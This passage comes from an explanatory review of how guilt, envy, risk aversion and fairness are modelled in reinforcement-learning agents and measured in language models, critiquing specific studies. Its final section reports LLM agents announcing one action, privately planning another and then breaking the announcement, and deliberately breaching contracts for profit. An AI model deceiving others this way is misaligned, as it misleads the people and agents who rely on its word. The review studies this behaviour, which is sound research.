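| Altruism plus fairness, k = 0.2 | own weight below 0.71 | own weight below 0.62 |

For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose an own weight of 0.3 and k = 0.2. An agent with these settings would work hard for Roberto whatever he did, and they report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders. Like Xu and colleagues, they tested agents only with others that had the same preference, so the high scores don't show how these agents would do alongside a selfish one.

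### Guessing what others earn

All of these agents need to know other agents' rewards. This is easy in a simulation, but a self-driving car has no access to the rewards of a car from another manufacturer. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not what they earn. It learns from its own experience which events bring rewards, and estimates what it would have earned in another agent's place. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can recognise that another agent gains a point when it eats one.

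The inequality-averse agents also estimated how much each agent could expect to earn from its current position. Without this look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor and one that has just eaten looks rich, even though apples are about to grow for both. In Cleanup, the agents that used both estimated rewards and look-ahead each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. They averaged 270 apples each, and their total was only about 12% below the 1,530 collected by the group whose poorest agent got nothing.

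They also produced more than inequality-averse agents that saw true rewards, and their poorest agent earned more than twice as much. With a strong guilt penalty, the agents that saw true rewards stopped eating altogether, as the arithmetic above implies when the penalty exceeds the reward for an apple. These agents also lacked the look-ahead, which is the likelier cause of their worse results, although Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards were the obstacle.

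Harvest was harder, and seven inequality-averse agents that saw each other's true rewards scored a combined −1,935 points per episode. At 51 points per fine, that is at least 38 fines. Hughes and colleagues had found that one envious agent could help by policing the others, but when every agent is averse to falling behind, fines can push the group's total below zero. Agents that estimated each other's rewards avoided this, mainly because their envy weight was lower. Agents that simply valued others' gains earned twice the selfish agents' total without seeing true rewards. Those that did see true rewards earned even more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

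The method still requires rewards to come from events that an observer can see and has experienced. In a version where each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window, inequality aversion with look-ahead collapsed because the agents were judging each other's prospects from unfamiliar parts of the map. Hughes and colleagues' agents had the same narrow view but received everyone's running totals directly.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether agents would take turns at an unpleasant job. In a game called Escape Room with five agents, three must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the other two can leave and collect 10 points each. Several kinds of prosocial agent learned to do this, but the same three always pulled the lever. Giving each agent a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes spread the losses more widely, but total earnings fell to about a quarter of the best possible,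 because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

### Agents with different rewards

Comparing rewards can also mislead when agents face different stakes. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, with the first-time offender's listed first.

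| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First-time offender cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First-time offender defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both cooperate, the repeat offender is 5 years worse off than the first-time offender. Defecting saves the repeat offender a year and narrows the gap to 2 years, so envy makes defection more attractive. Even when betrayed, the first-time offender is still better off than the defector and is the one who feels guilty.

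Demir and colleagues solve this by rescaling each agent's running total between its lowest and highest values so far. In the prisoners' case, a similar rescaling gives the defector 1 and the betrayed cooperator 0, which correctly shows who took advantage of whom. They also hold agents with more influence over the environment to a higher standard, and replace information about the whole group with local feedback. In their asymmetric games, agents with these changes learned to cooperate faster than agents with the standard formulas.

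Rescaling can hide deprivation if an agent has been poor from the start. An agent that has never had more than 2 apples scores 1 when it has 2, the same as an agent at its personal best of 50.

In a survey by De Jong and colleagues, people offered more in an ultimatum game when the other player was ten times poorer than they were, and less when the other player was ten times richer. They proposed dividing each agent's payoff by a priority number before comparing payoffs, so that an agent with twice the priority needs twice the payoff to count as equal. Someone has to set these priorities, and learning agents may not adjust for such differences on their own. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of five agents and 1 point to the rest, all the agents kept eating about the same number, whichever preference they had, so the two earned about twice the reward of the others.

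### Where the weights come from

Most of these results depend on weights that researchers found by trying many values in the same game. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead tried to measure a guilt weight in people. They used data from 40 participants who chose between safe payoffs and 50–50 gambles, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and rated their happiness during the task. The guilt weight, estimated at 1.118, was the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

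Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. If an agent gambled and its partner got less than the gamble's average payoff, the agent's reward fell by the shortfall times the guilt weight. With a weight of 1.118, the agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% for people. They chose it 39.8% of the time with a weight of 1 and 10.1% with a weight of 0.

The match is probably a coincidence. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are consistent with any weight between about −13 and 16. The units also differ, since the human figure is in happiness points per bad result and the agents' weight multiplies a shortfall in payoff. Each condition had only one training run. The experiment shows that a weight near 1.1 reproduces people's average caution in this task, but a search over weights would have found that too.

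Another option is to let training set the weights on agents' social preferences. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior of Networked Mixed-Motive Learning Agents* (2026) used population-based training, which runs many copies of the agents at once and repeatedly replaces the settings of the weaker copies with variations on those of the stronger ones. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups with several social preferences and self-adjusting weights earned more in total than groups with any one of the preferences alone. The gain could come from adjusting the weights or from combining the preferences.

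Automatic tuning also needs a target, and the choice of target can change which kind of agent does best. When Mohamed and colleagues ranked Cleanup groups by total reward, they picked a group that saw true rewards. Ranking by the geometric mean of the agents' rewards, which falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing, led them to pick a group that estimated rewards instead.

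## How much risk and inequality aversion do language models show?

Researchers have to infer a general-purpose language model's guilt and envy weights from its choices, as economists do with people, because nobody writes these weights into the model.

### From choices to parameters

Suppose a model can keep 10 points or split them equally with another player. As in the earlier dictator game, keeping everything has a utility of 10 − 10β and splitting has a utility of 5, so a model that always maximised utility would split whenever β was above ½. In practice, models often give different answers to the same question. Researchers allow for this with a logit choice rule, which makes better options more likely but not certain:

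P(split) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_split − U_keep)/λ))

Here λ measures noise. With β = 0.6, splitting is better by 1 unit of utility. The model then splits 73% of the time if λ is 1, but only 52% of the time if λ is 10.

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. If a model split the points in 73 of 100 trials, β = 0.6 with λ = 1 and β = 0.7 with λ = 2 would both fit perfectly. A question in which the equal option paid only 4 each could distinguish them, because the first pair of values predicts that the model would choose that option 50% of the time and the second predicts 62%.

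Language models also use the logit rule to pick each token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives every possible next token a score, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that if a model must answer "A" or "B", its scores for the two letters play the role of utilities. They read these scores directly from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. With most closed models, they repeated each question 20 to 50 times instead. The equivalence between scores and utilities holds for any scores, even ones that depend on which option comes first, so it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences.

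### Splitting a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play a version of the dictator game. The other player could refuse the offer, but the model would then keep the whole pot, so a selfish model had no reason to offer anything. Most offered close to half, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

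Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more inequality-averse than people. For the eight more generous models, the fitted guilt parameter was between 1.5 and 3.7, compared with a human average of about 0.33, and the envy parameter was between 1.1 and 2.3, compared with about 0.47. (These figures are converted from the logarithms printed in the paper, which uses α for guilt and β for envy.) All eight guilt values are above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible for people.

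However, dictator offers can't determine all three of guilt β, envy α and λ. Each extra point given away changes utility by 2β − 1 up to an equal split, and by −(1 + 2α) after that. The probability of each offer depends only on these two numbers divided by λ, so the offers give only two known quantities for three unknowns. For Mistral v0.3, the published estimates are a guilt of 1.81, an envy of 1.66 and a λ of 0.34. A guilt of 0.90, an envy of 0.16 and a λ of 0.10 would give each offer the same probability as the published estimates do.

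The published fits support the conclusion's claim about guilt but not its claim about envy. If envy isn't negative, they imply a guilt of at least about 0.7, twice the human average, for all eight models.

The generous offers may also come from confusing this game with an ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified offering 40% by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in an ultimatum game, but here a refusal would have given Phi 4 everything. Gemma 3 seems to have made the same mistake even though it offered nothing, since it expected the other player to accept a tiny amount.

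### GPT-4o in three games

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Chen and Hansen, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves first, in ultimatum games and in trust games. In a trust game, one player can hand over money, which then grows, and the other either returns a share or keeps it all. GPT-4o played 18 scenarios 50 times each. When its partner cooperated first in the dilemmas, GPT-4o also cooperated 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people in the same scenarios.

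Chen, Hansen and Lu later gave different estimates in a policy paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. The human figures come from 112 people studied by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

| | GPT-4o (Lu and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy | 0.035 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian weight | 0.05 | not clearly above 0 | 0.10 |

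Both papers report much higher guilt estimates for GPT-4o than for people, but their envy estimates for GPT-4o differ by a factor of five. The lower envy estimate fits the published choices better. In one ultimatum scenario, the responder could accept 20 points while the proposer got 80, or refuse and leave both with 10. With the higher envy estimate of 0.18, accepting has a utility of 20 − 0.18 × 60 = 9.2, compared with 10 for refusing, so GPT-4o should lean towards refusing, but it accepted 96% of the time.

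We can learn little from the guilt estimate about how much GPT-4o would give up to cooperate. In the most tempting dilemma, a player whose partner has cooperated can take 90 and leave the partner 10, or cooperate for 45 each. Cooperating there requires guilt above 0.56, and no other scenario requires more than 0.5. GPT-4o cooperated in nearly all the scenarios, so its choices mainly show that its guilt is above 0.56, if guilt is why it cooperated.

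Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o may instead follow a fixed rule to cooperate when possible, because its choices barely respond to payoffs. But there is slight evidence that payoffs matter. GPT-4o returned cooperation 86 to 90% of the time in the three scenarios that require a guilt of 0.5 or more, and at least 98% of the time in the others, a difference in the direction the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts.

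OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, instead behaved like agents that care only about their own payoff. They almost never cooperated, and they accepted ultimatum offers. A guilt parameter of about 0.6 therefore describes GPT-4o, not language models in general.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more guilt (0.542) than envy (0.454) for a version of Google's Gemma in the ultimatum game. The envy figure doesn't match Gemma's behaviour. A responder with an envy of 0.454 would refuse offers below about 24% of the pot, but Gemma accepted any positive offer.

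### The Kantian term

Besides guilt and envy, Lu and colleagues included a term for Kantian morality, the idea that one should act by a rule one could want everybody to follow. Before the penalties for guilt and envy, the agent's utility is

(1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what it expects the partner to do) + κ × (own payoff if the partner used the same strategy)

In the joint enterprise from the first section, Susan loses 1 point by working hard, whatever Roberto does. If he copied her, she would get 7 by working hard and 6 by slacking, a gain of 1 point. She therefore works hard if κ is above 1 − κ, that is, above ½. This choice doesn't depend on what she expects Roberto to do, whereas guilt makes her work hard only if she is confident enough that he will too.

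Telling these motives apart requires knowing what the agent expects, so Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict its partner's choices. If a model expects its partner to act exactly as it does, its choices give no information about κ, because the two payoffs in the formula are the same. GPT-4o almost always returned cooperation but expected only 67% of partners to do so, which avoids this problem. Its κ of 0.05 is far too low to explain its cooperation.

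### Risk aversion in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster measured risk aversion by asking models to choose between investment portfolios. They tested twelve models in June 2026, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemma 4, and made each one answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Each question gave the expected return μ and standard deviation σ of two portfolios, in percent. The fitted utility was

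μ − γ(σ² + μ²)

where a higher γ means more risk aversion. (The paper calls this parameter β.) Every model had a positive γ, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For an investor with all their wealth in the portfolio, this is roughly equivalent to a ρ between 0.6 and 2.3. The median for people was between 2 and 3 in the experiment by Carlsson and colleagues, though the choices there were about income rather than investments.

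The noise in a model's choices matters as much as its γ. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one has 12% and 30%. An agent with γ below 0.0066 should prefer the riskier one. The last column gives the choice probabilities that the estimates imply.

| Model | γ | λ | Chance of choosing the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 95% |
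| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 1.6 | 87% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 3.5 | about 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 2.6 | about 47% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 10.2 | 40% |

Ministral is the most risk-averse of the twelve models, but it would still choose the riskier portfolio 40% of the time because its choices depend only weakly on the utilities.

In some respects, the models chose very consistently. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and they rarely ranked A above B and B above C but C above A. But they were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In 42% of cases where two portfolios had equal utility under the fitted formula, the seven open-weight models chose the same position before and after the researchers swapped the options. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both originals also changed the odds of choosing one original over the other.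 GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a nearly sixfold change in those odds.

Buchanan and Foster fitted only this formula, so their results don't show whether prospect theory would fit the data better. The formula fits some models much less closely than others, and it fits Claude 4.6 Sonnet least closely.

### Changing the words

The same researchers repeated the test with two other wordings. One laid out the portfolios like a compact table, and the other replaced a few words with synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". These are the resulting values of γ for five of the models.

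| Model | Original | Compact table | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

Gemma 4 barely changed with the compact table, but Llama 3.1 8B went from being one of the most risk-averse models to being almost risk-neutral. So even the finding that every model is risk-averse depends on the wording.

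Asking for an explanation first didn't make the estimates more stable. Among four small models, γ fell by more than 40% in two and rose by about a quarter in the others. All four also became more biased towards one position. When two portfolios were equally good, the odds that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the first rose from about 1.2:1 to almost 14:1.

Asking models to explain their choices made less difference when they divided money. In the dictator game, it changed the average offer by at most about 6% of the pot. GPT-4o also behaved the same whether Lu and colleagues valued each point at 50 cents or 5,000 dollars, but this is a weak test of whether stakes matter because the model never receives the money.

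The role a model plays can matter far more. Cook and colleagues asked the model to advise the person dividing the pot in a dictator game, to divide it as a direct participant ("you"), or to play "Player A" in a game described in the third person. The table gives the average share offered when the model was not asked for its reasons.

| Model | Adviser | Direct participant | Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
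| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |

Mistral Small 3.1 would look selfish if tested as an adviser and fair-minded if tested as Player A. An adviser's job is to serve the client, so it may be reasonable to recommend a smaller gift than the adviser would personally give. But that doesn't explain why the two descriptions of the model's own role produced such different results.

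Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer a buyer a discount but would get the full price if the buyer refused. Offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' stated reasoning suggests that the disguise had this effect partly because it stopped them from recalling research on dictator games. But giving an institutional buyer a discount also differs from sharing money with a person, and people might be less generous in the trade too.

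Giving the models a persona, such as a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas, had little effect except on Gemma 3. Directly changing a model's internal activity had a larger effect. The researchers recorded how this activity differed between prompts that described the model as "rationally optimizing" and prompts that described it as "fair and equitable". Adding or subtracting this difference while the model answered moved its offers towards nothing or towards half.

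### Predicting choices in another game

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether fitted preferences carry over between three social dilemmas. These were a public goods game, a game in which players had to raise enough money together to avoid a likely loss, and a game in which they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

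Their utility function has weights for the model's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters describe imperfect decision-making, such as giving less weight to later rounds, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action or sometimes choosing at random. Without these parameters, poor planning can look like selfishness in the fitted weights. For example, a model that looks only one step ahead may exhaust a shared resource even if it gives weight to others' payoffs, because it doesn't take the later shortage into account.

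The researchers gave the models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play the dilemmas and take 15 standard preference tests. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played, even though the personas were meant to give them the same priorities in both. Preferences estimated from one dilemma predicted choices in the others better than the tests did, and allowing for imperfect decisions improved predictions for situations not used in the fitting.

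These results support estimating a model's preferences in games that resemble its intended use, rather than with a questionnaire or a dictator game. They are weaker evidence that a model has preferences of its own, because a model given a persona with instructions to value equality could make similar choices in all three dilemmas. The weights also varied between games, although the personas' broad priorities usually remained recognisable.

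### Training a model to have a chosen utility

If a model's default preferences are unsuitable, a developer can try to replace them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B so that the difference between its scores for "A" and "B" matched the difference in utility for a chosen γ. They also penalised it for favouring an option because of its position or being swayed by a clearly worse third option.

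On new portfolios, a model trained for a γ of 0.0045 had a measured γ of 0.00456, and one trained for 0.0001 had 0.000087. Both are close to their targets, but the targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper states that they fall inside. The bias towards one position almost disappeared. The test used only the kind of question the models were trained on, so it doesn't show that they would be equally cautious about, say, a risky contract.

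Lu and colleagues tested whether a trained preference carries over to other games. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, one selfish and one Kantian with κ = 0.5, each on 400 examples from sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Each example showed step by step how to calculate the best choice, assuming that partners cooperate as often as people do.

In one example for the selfish version, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The second player should always defect. The first player expects the second to return cooperation 28% of the time, so cooperating yields 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 ≈ 47. Defecting yields only about 44, because few partners cooperate after a defection, so even a selfish first player should cooperate.

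The researchers then estimated each version's parameters from all three kinds of game.

| | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version (target) | Kantian version (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| Kantian weight | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |

Both versions behaved differently from the original, but neither matched its target. As intended, the selfish version never returned cooperation in the dilemmas. But it always cooperated when it moved first, even when its own predictions implied that defecting would earn more (in one dilemma, about 50 points rather than 28). It had apparently learned the most common answer in its training examples rather than the calculation behind the answers. In the trust game, where a selfish agent would keep everything, it returned a share 55% of the time. It also refused every ultimatum offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with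 10.

The training also had effects outside these games. When asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, the selfish version reported less willingness to buy one if family members would be riding in it, while the Kantian version's answers stayed the same. In a simulated market with two sellers, the Kantian version had the weakest tendency to keep prices high. Chen and colleagues also report that Kantian training raised a score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 0.22 to 0.84. The jailbreak test involves no payoffs, so the improvement may come from practice in step-by-step reasoning rather than from the Kantian utility.

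## How often do AI agents break their commitments, and in which situations?

AI agents have broken their commitments at rates from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the game and the prompt. Unlike in the last section's experiments, the models in these studies announced what they would do before choosing, and researchers counted how often they then did something else.

### Six games with assigned announcements

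In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi and colleagues tested nine models in six games. Each game has three to five players, who all choose at the same time.

| Game | Choice | Payoff to a player |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; for not volunteering, 1 if somebody else does and −5 if nobody does |
| Diner's Dilemma | cheap or expensive dish | 5 for the cheap dish or 10 for the expensive one, minus an equal share of the bill (the dishes cost 2 and 8) |
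| El Farol Bar | go or stay home | 0 for staying; for going, 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise |
| Tragedy of the Commons | catch 0 to 5 fish | the number caught, or 0 for everyone if the total is above three per player |
| Public Goods | put 0 to 5 tokens in a pot | tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pot |
| Weakest Link | effort from 0 to 5 | 3 × the lowest effort in the group − 2 × own effort |

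In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, one action gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 in enjoyment and only 1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, a net gain of 3.80. But each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. In the other four games, the best action depends on what the other players do.

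Shi and colleagues wrote every announcement into the prompt, including the model's own. They told the model that it had publicly announced, say, 2 fish, listed the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual choice. The other players existed only in the prompt. The researchers worked through the possible combinations of announcements, asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

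On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made almost no difference.

An agent that believes the other players' announcements and always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself would break half of its own announcements in the three games with two options and about five in six in the games with six options, or about 67% overall. An agent that chose at random would also break 67%. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7%, so we can infer very little about its motives from the overall rate.

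### Who gains from a deviation

Shi and colleagues sorted deviations from commitments by their effect on the agent's payoff and on the group, assuming that everyone else keeps their word. For each kind of deviation, they calculated how often the models made it in the scenarios where it was possible.

| Kind of deviation | Agent's payoff | Group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | no worse off | 72.9% |
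| Selfish | rises | worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | no better off | 19.3% |

Suppose three players share the lake, which collapses if they catch more than 9 fish. The agent has announced 2 and the others have announced 4 each, for a total of 10. If the agent keeps its word, nobody gets anything. Catching 1 fish instead saves the lake and earns the agent 1, so it is a win-win deviation. Catching none also saves the lake, and counts as altruistic even though the agent would also have got nothing by keeping its word.

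Shi and colleagues infer from the first two rates that most models are more willing to break their word when doing so harms nobody. The 38.4% is misleading because it averages over games where a selfish deviation was possible but not the best one available. In the Weakest Link, suppose an agent has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 3. Keeping its word yields 9 − 10 = −1. Dropping to 2 yields 2 and hurts the group, but dropping to 3 yields 3 and hurts nobody. A model that sensibly chooses 3 counts as having passed up a selfish opportunity.

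In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, an agent can gain only at the group's expense. Judging by the rates for these games, the models took about three quarters of such opportunities in the first and two thirds in the second, close to the 72.9% for deviations that harmed nobody. But the models differed widely. In Public Goods, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B took essentially every opportunity, while Qwen3-30B took none.

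Some of the sabotaging deviations look like mistakes, such as catching so many fish that the lake collapses. Others may be bets that the other players will break their commitments too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced in every El Farol scenario with three or four players, and doing so lowered its payoff as often as it raised it.

### Explanations and instructions

The models also gave a brief reason for each choice. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the 20,428 reasons given for choices that broke an announcement. About half did not mention the announcement. Roughly one in six either described the choice in terms such as lying or breaking a promise, or reasoned strategically, for example by noting that others might also deviate.

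How often a model broke its word did not predict how it explained itself. GPT-5-mini left the announcement out of 83% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B out of 19%, although they broke their word at similar rates (67% and 57%). Shi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly broke their word by pursuing payoff without reflection rather than by deliberately deceiving. Omitting the announcement is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the prompt asked for brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning their models show.

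The main result, 56.6%, is a rate for agents with selfish instructions. The prompt instructed every model to maximise its own payout and gave it no reason to keep its announcement, so a model that kept its word when that lowered its payout would have been going against the only goal it was given. The same models might behave differently with a neutral prompt.

Another problem is that the models were assigned their announcements. A model has less reason to honour a statement it never made, so one that is willing to break an assigned commitment might still keep its own. This is at least as plausible as Shi and colleagues' argument that such a model would probably break its own commitments as well.

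### Ten rounds with their own announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, from July 2026, Shi and colleagues let agents make their own announcements in the same six games. Five agents running on the same model played together for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then announced in turn, read all the announcements and privately chose their actions. After seeing the results, they rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and they saw these ratings in the next round.

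The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke, over 20 runs of each combination.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

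The average over all 18 combinations is 49%. No model was honest or dishonest throughout, and the ranking of the three depends on the game. Llama was the most reliable in the Tragedy of the Commons and the least reliable in the other five games.

All three models broke their commitments least or second-least often in the Weakest Link. If everyone announces an effort of 5 and the others follow through, an agent does best by choosing 5 too, which makes the announcement what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing. Claude agents earned the maximum of 5 points in every round of every run. In the April study, where the experimenters chose the announcements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke half of them in this game. The two results come from different Claude models, but an agent that writes its own announcement can at least choose one it has an incentive to keep.

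In the Volunteer's Dilemma, broken promises that look harmless individually can together hurt everyone. If two agents have promised to volunteer, either can back out without making anyone worse off, provided the other does not. In the first round, 60% of Claude agents and 98% of Llama agents promised to volunteer and then didn't. Nobody volunteered in any of the 20 runs with either model, so every agent lost 5 points. The April study would have classed many of these decisions as win-win, because it assumes that the other players keep their word.

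Agents sometimes became more honest with experience. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, and Claude went from 100% to 8%. By the last round, GPT-5.2 agents earned 5.03 points on average, which means they were contributing almost nothing and announcing it. Claude agents earned 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about 2 tokens out of 5. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 became less honest, with the share of announcements it broke rising from 10% to a peak of 38%.

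### Were the breaches planned?

Across the 18 combinations, agents had already planned in private to break about four in five of the announcements they broke. The share was above 99% for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma and for Llama in the El Farol Bar.

GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the clearest exception. Only 4.5% of its breaches were planned, so it mostly announced the action it intended to take and changed it later. It may have been reacting to the other agents' announcements, since an agent has no need to volunteer once another has promised to.

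A model's written plan may not be the real cause of its actions, so Shi and colleagues describe their measure as self-reported premeditation. The design of the prompts also made it easier for plans and actions to match. In the planning prompt, the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, and it saw this plan again in the final prompt before choosing. An agent that just kept its answer consistent with the text in its prompt would look as though it was carrying out a scheme. The instruction to maximise its own outcome also remained in place.

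### The Diner's Dilemma in detail

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke almost all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama agents did the reverse. Because all five GPT agents ordered the expensive dish, none gained an advantage, and each earned 2 points in every round.

Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points on average, close to the 3 points they would get if all of them cooperated by ordering the cheap dish. Any one of them could have earned 6.80 by keeping its word while the others ordered the cheap dish. The agents planned to break their word but earned less by doing so, so the breaches were not strategic. Although all of the agents were cooperating, they gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5.

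Llama did much the same in the El Farol Bar. Its agents announced that they would go, then stayed at home and earned 0. With the bar empty, an agent that went as announced would have earned 10. If each agent was trying to keep the others away, it should have gone itself. The rate of 98.6% in this game is therefore very weak evidence of greed.

When Claude agents played among themselves, all of them broke their announcements in the first round. Only 6% did in the second round, and the rate averaged about 19% from then on. The rate fell because the agents changed what they announced. They still ordered the expensive dish almost every time and earned 2 points on average.

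Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed Claude and GPT agents. In the first round, about 90% announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they report, both models truthfully announced the expensive dish, so the rate of broken commitments was zero. Trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4 as the agents came to rely on each other to be selfish, although the orders and payoffs had not changed.

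This can't have happened in every mixed group. Agents that break no announcements from the fourth round on can break at most 30% of them over ten rounds. In groups of four GPT agents and one Claude agent that announced last, the GPT agents broke 76% on average. The description fits other arrangements much better, such as groups of four Claude agents and one GPT agent that announced first, where GPT averaged 21% and Claude 10%.

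A lone Llama agent did badly in mixed groups. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 points per round among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. It earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. A lone Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned 5.99.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as binding, and so orders the cheap dish when the others announce it, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. The results fit this explanation poorly. The payoffs imply that the lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish more often with Claude agents (about 52% of rounds) than with GPT agents (about 31%), even though the Claude agents announced the cheap dish only about 14% of the time and the GPT agents about 79%. When Llama agents played only with each other, they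 almost always ordered the cheap dish even after all of them had announced the expensive one. Llama's willingness to order the cheap dish clearly made it exploitable, but that willingness doesn't seem to come from trust in announcements.

### Contracts with newer models

The catering experiment by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues used newer models and longer commitments. A customer made six payments and a supplier made five deliveries, in alternate weeks. The researchers wrote the 180 contracts for this part themselves, so the models were again carrying out commitments they had not made. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

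Claude Opus 5.5 then read the models' reasoning at each first breach and judged whether the model had knowingly fallen short for profit, planned badly or misread the terms.

| Role and model | Contracts the model broke first | Classified breaches judged deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% |
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% |
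| Supplier, Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% |
| Supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 50% |
| Supplier, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% |

Customers rarely break a contract by accident, since they only have to pay. Suppliers have to buy ingredients at changing prices and can run out of stock or cash. About two thirds of the Gemini supplier's breaches were planning failures of this kind. Only 8 of its 180 contracts ended in a deliberate breach, compared with 67 for the Claude supplier. Counting every missed delivery as deliberate would make the two suppliers look much more alike than they are.

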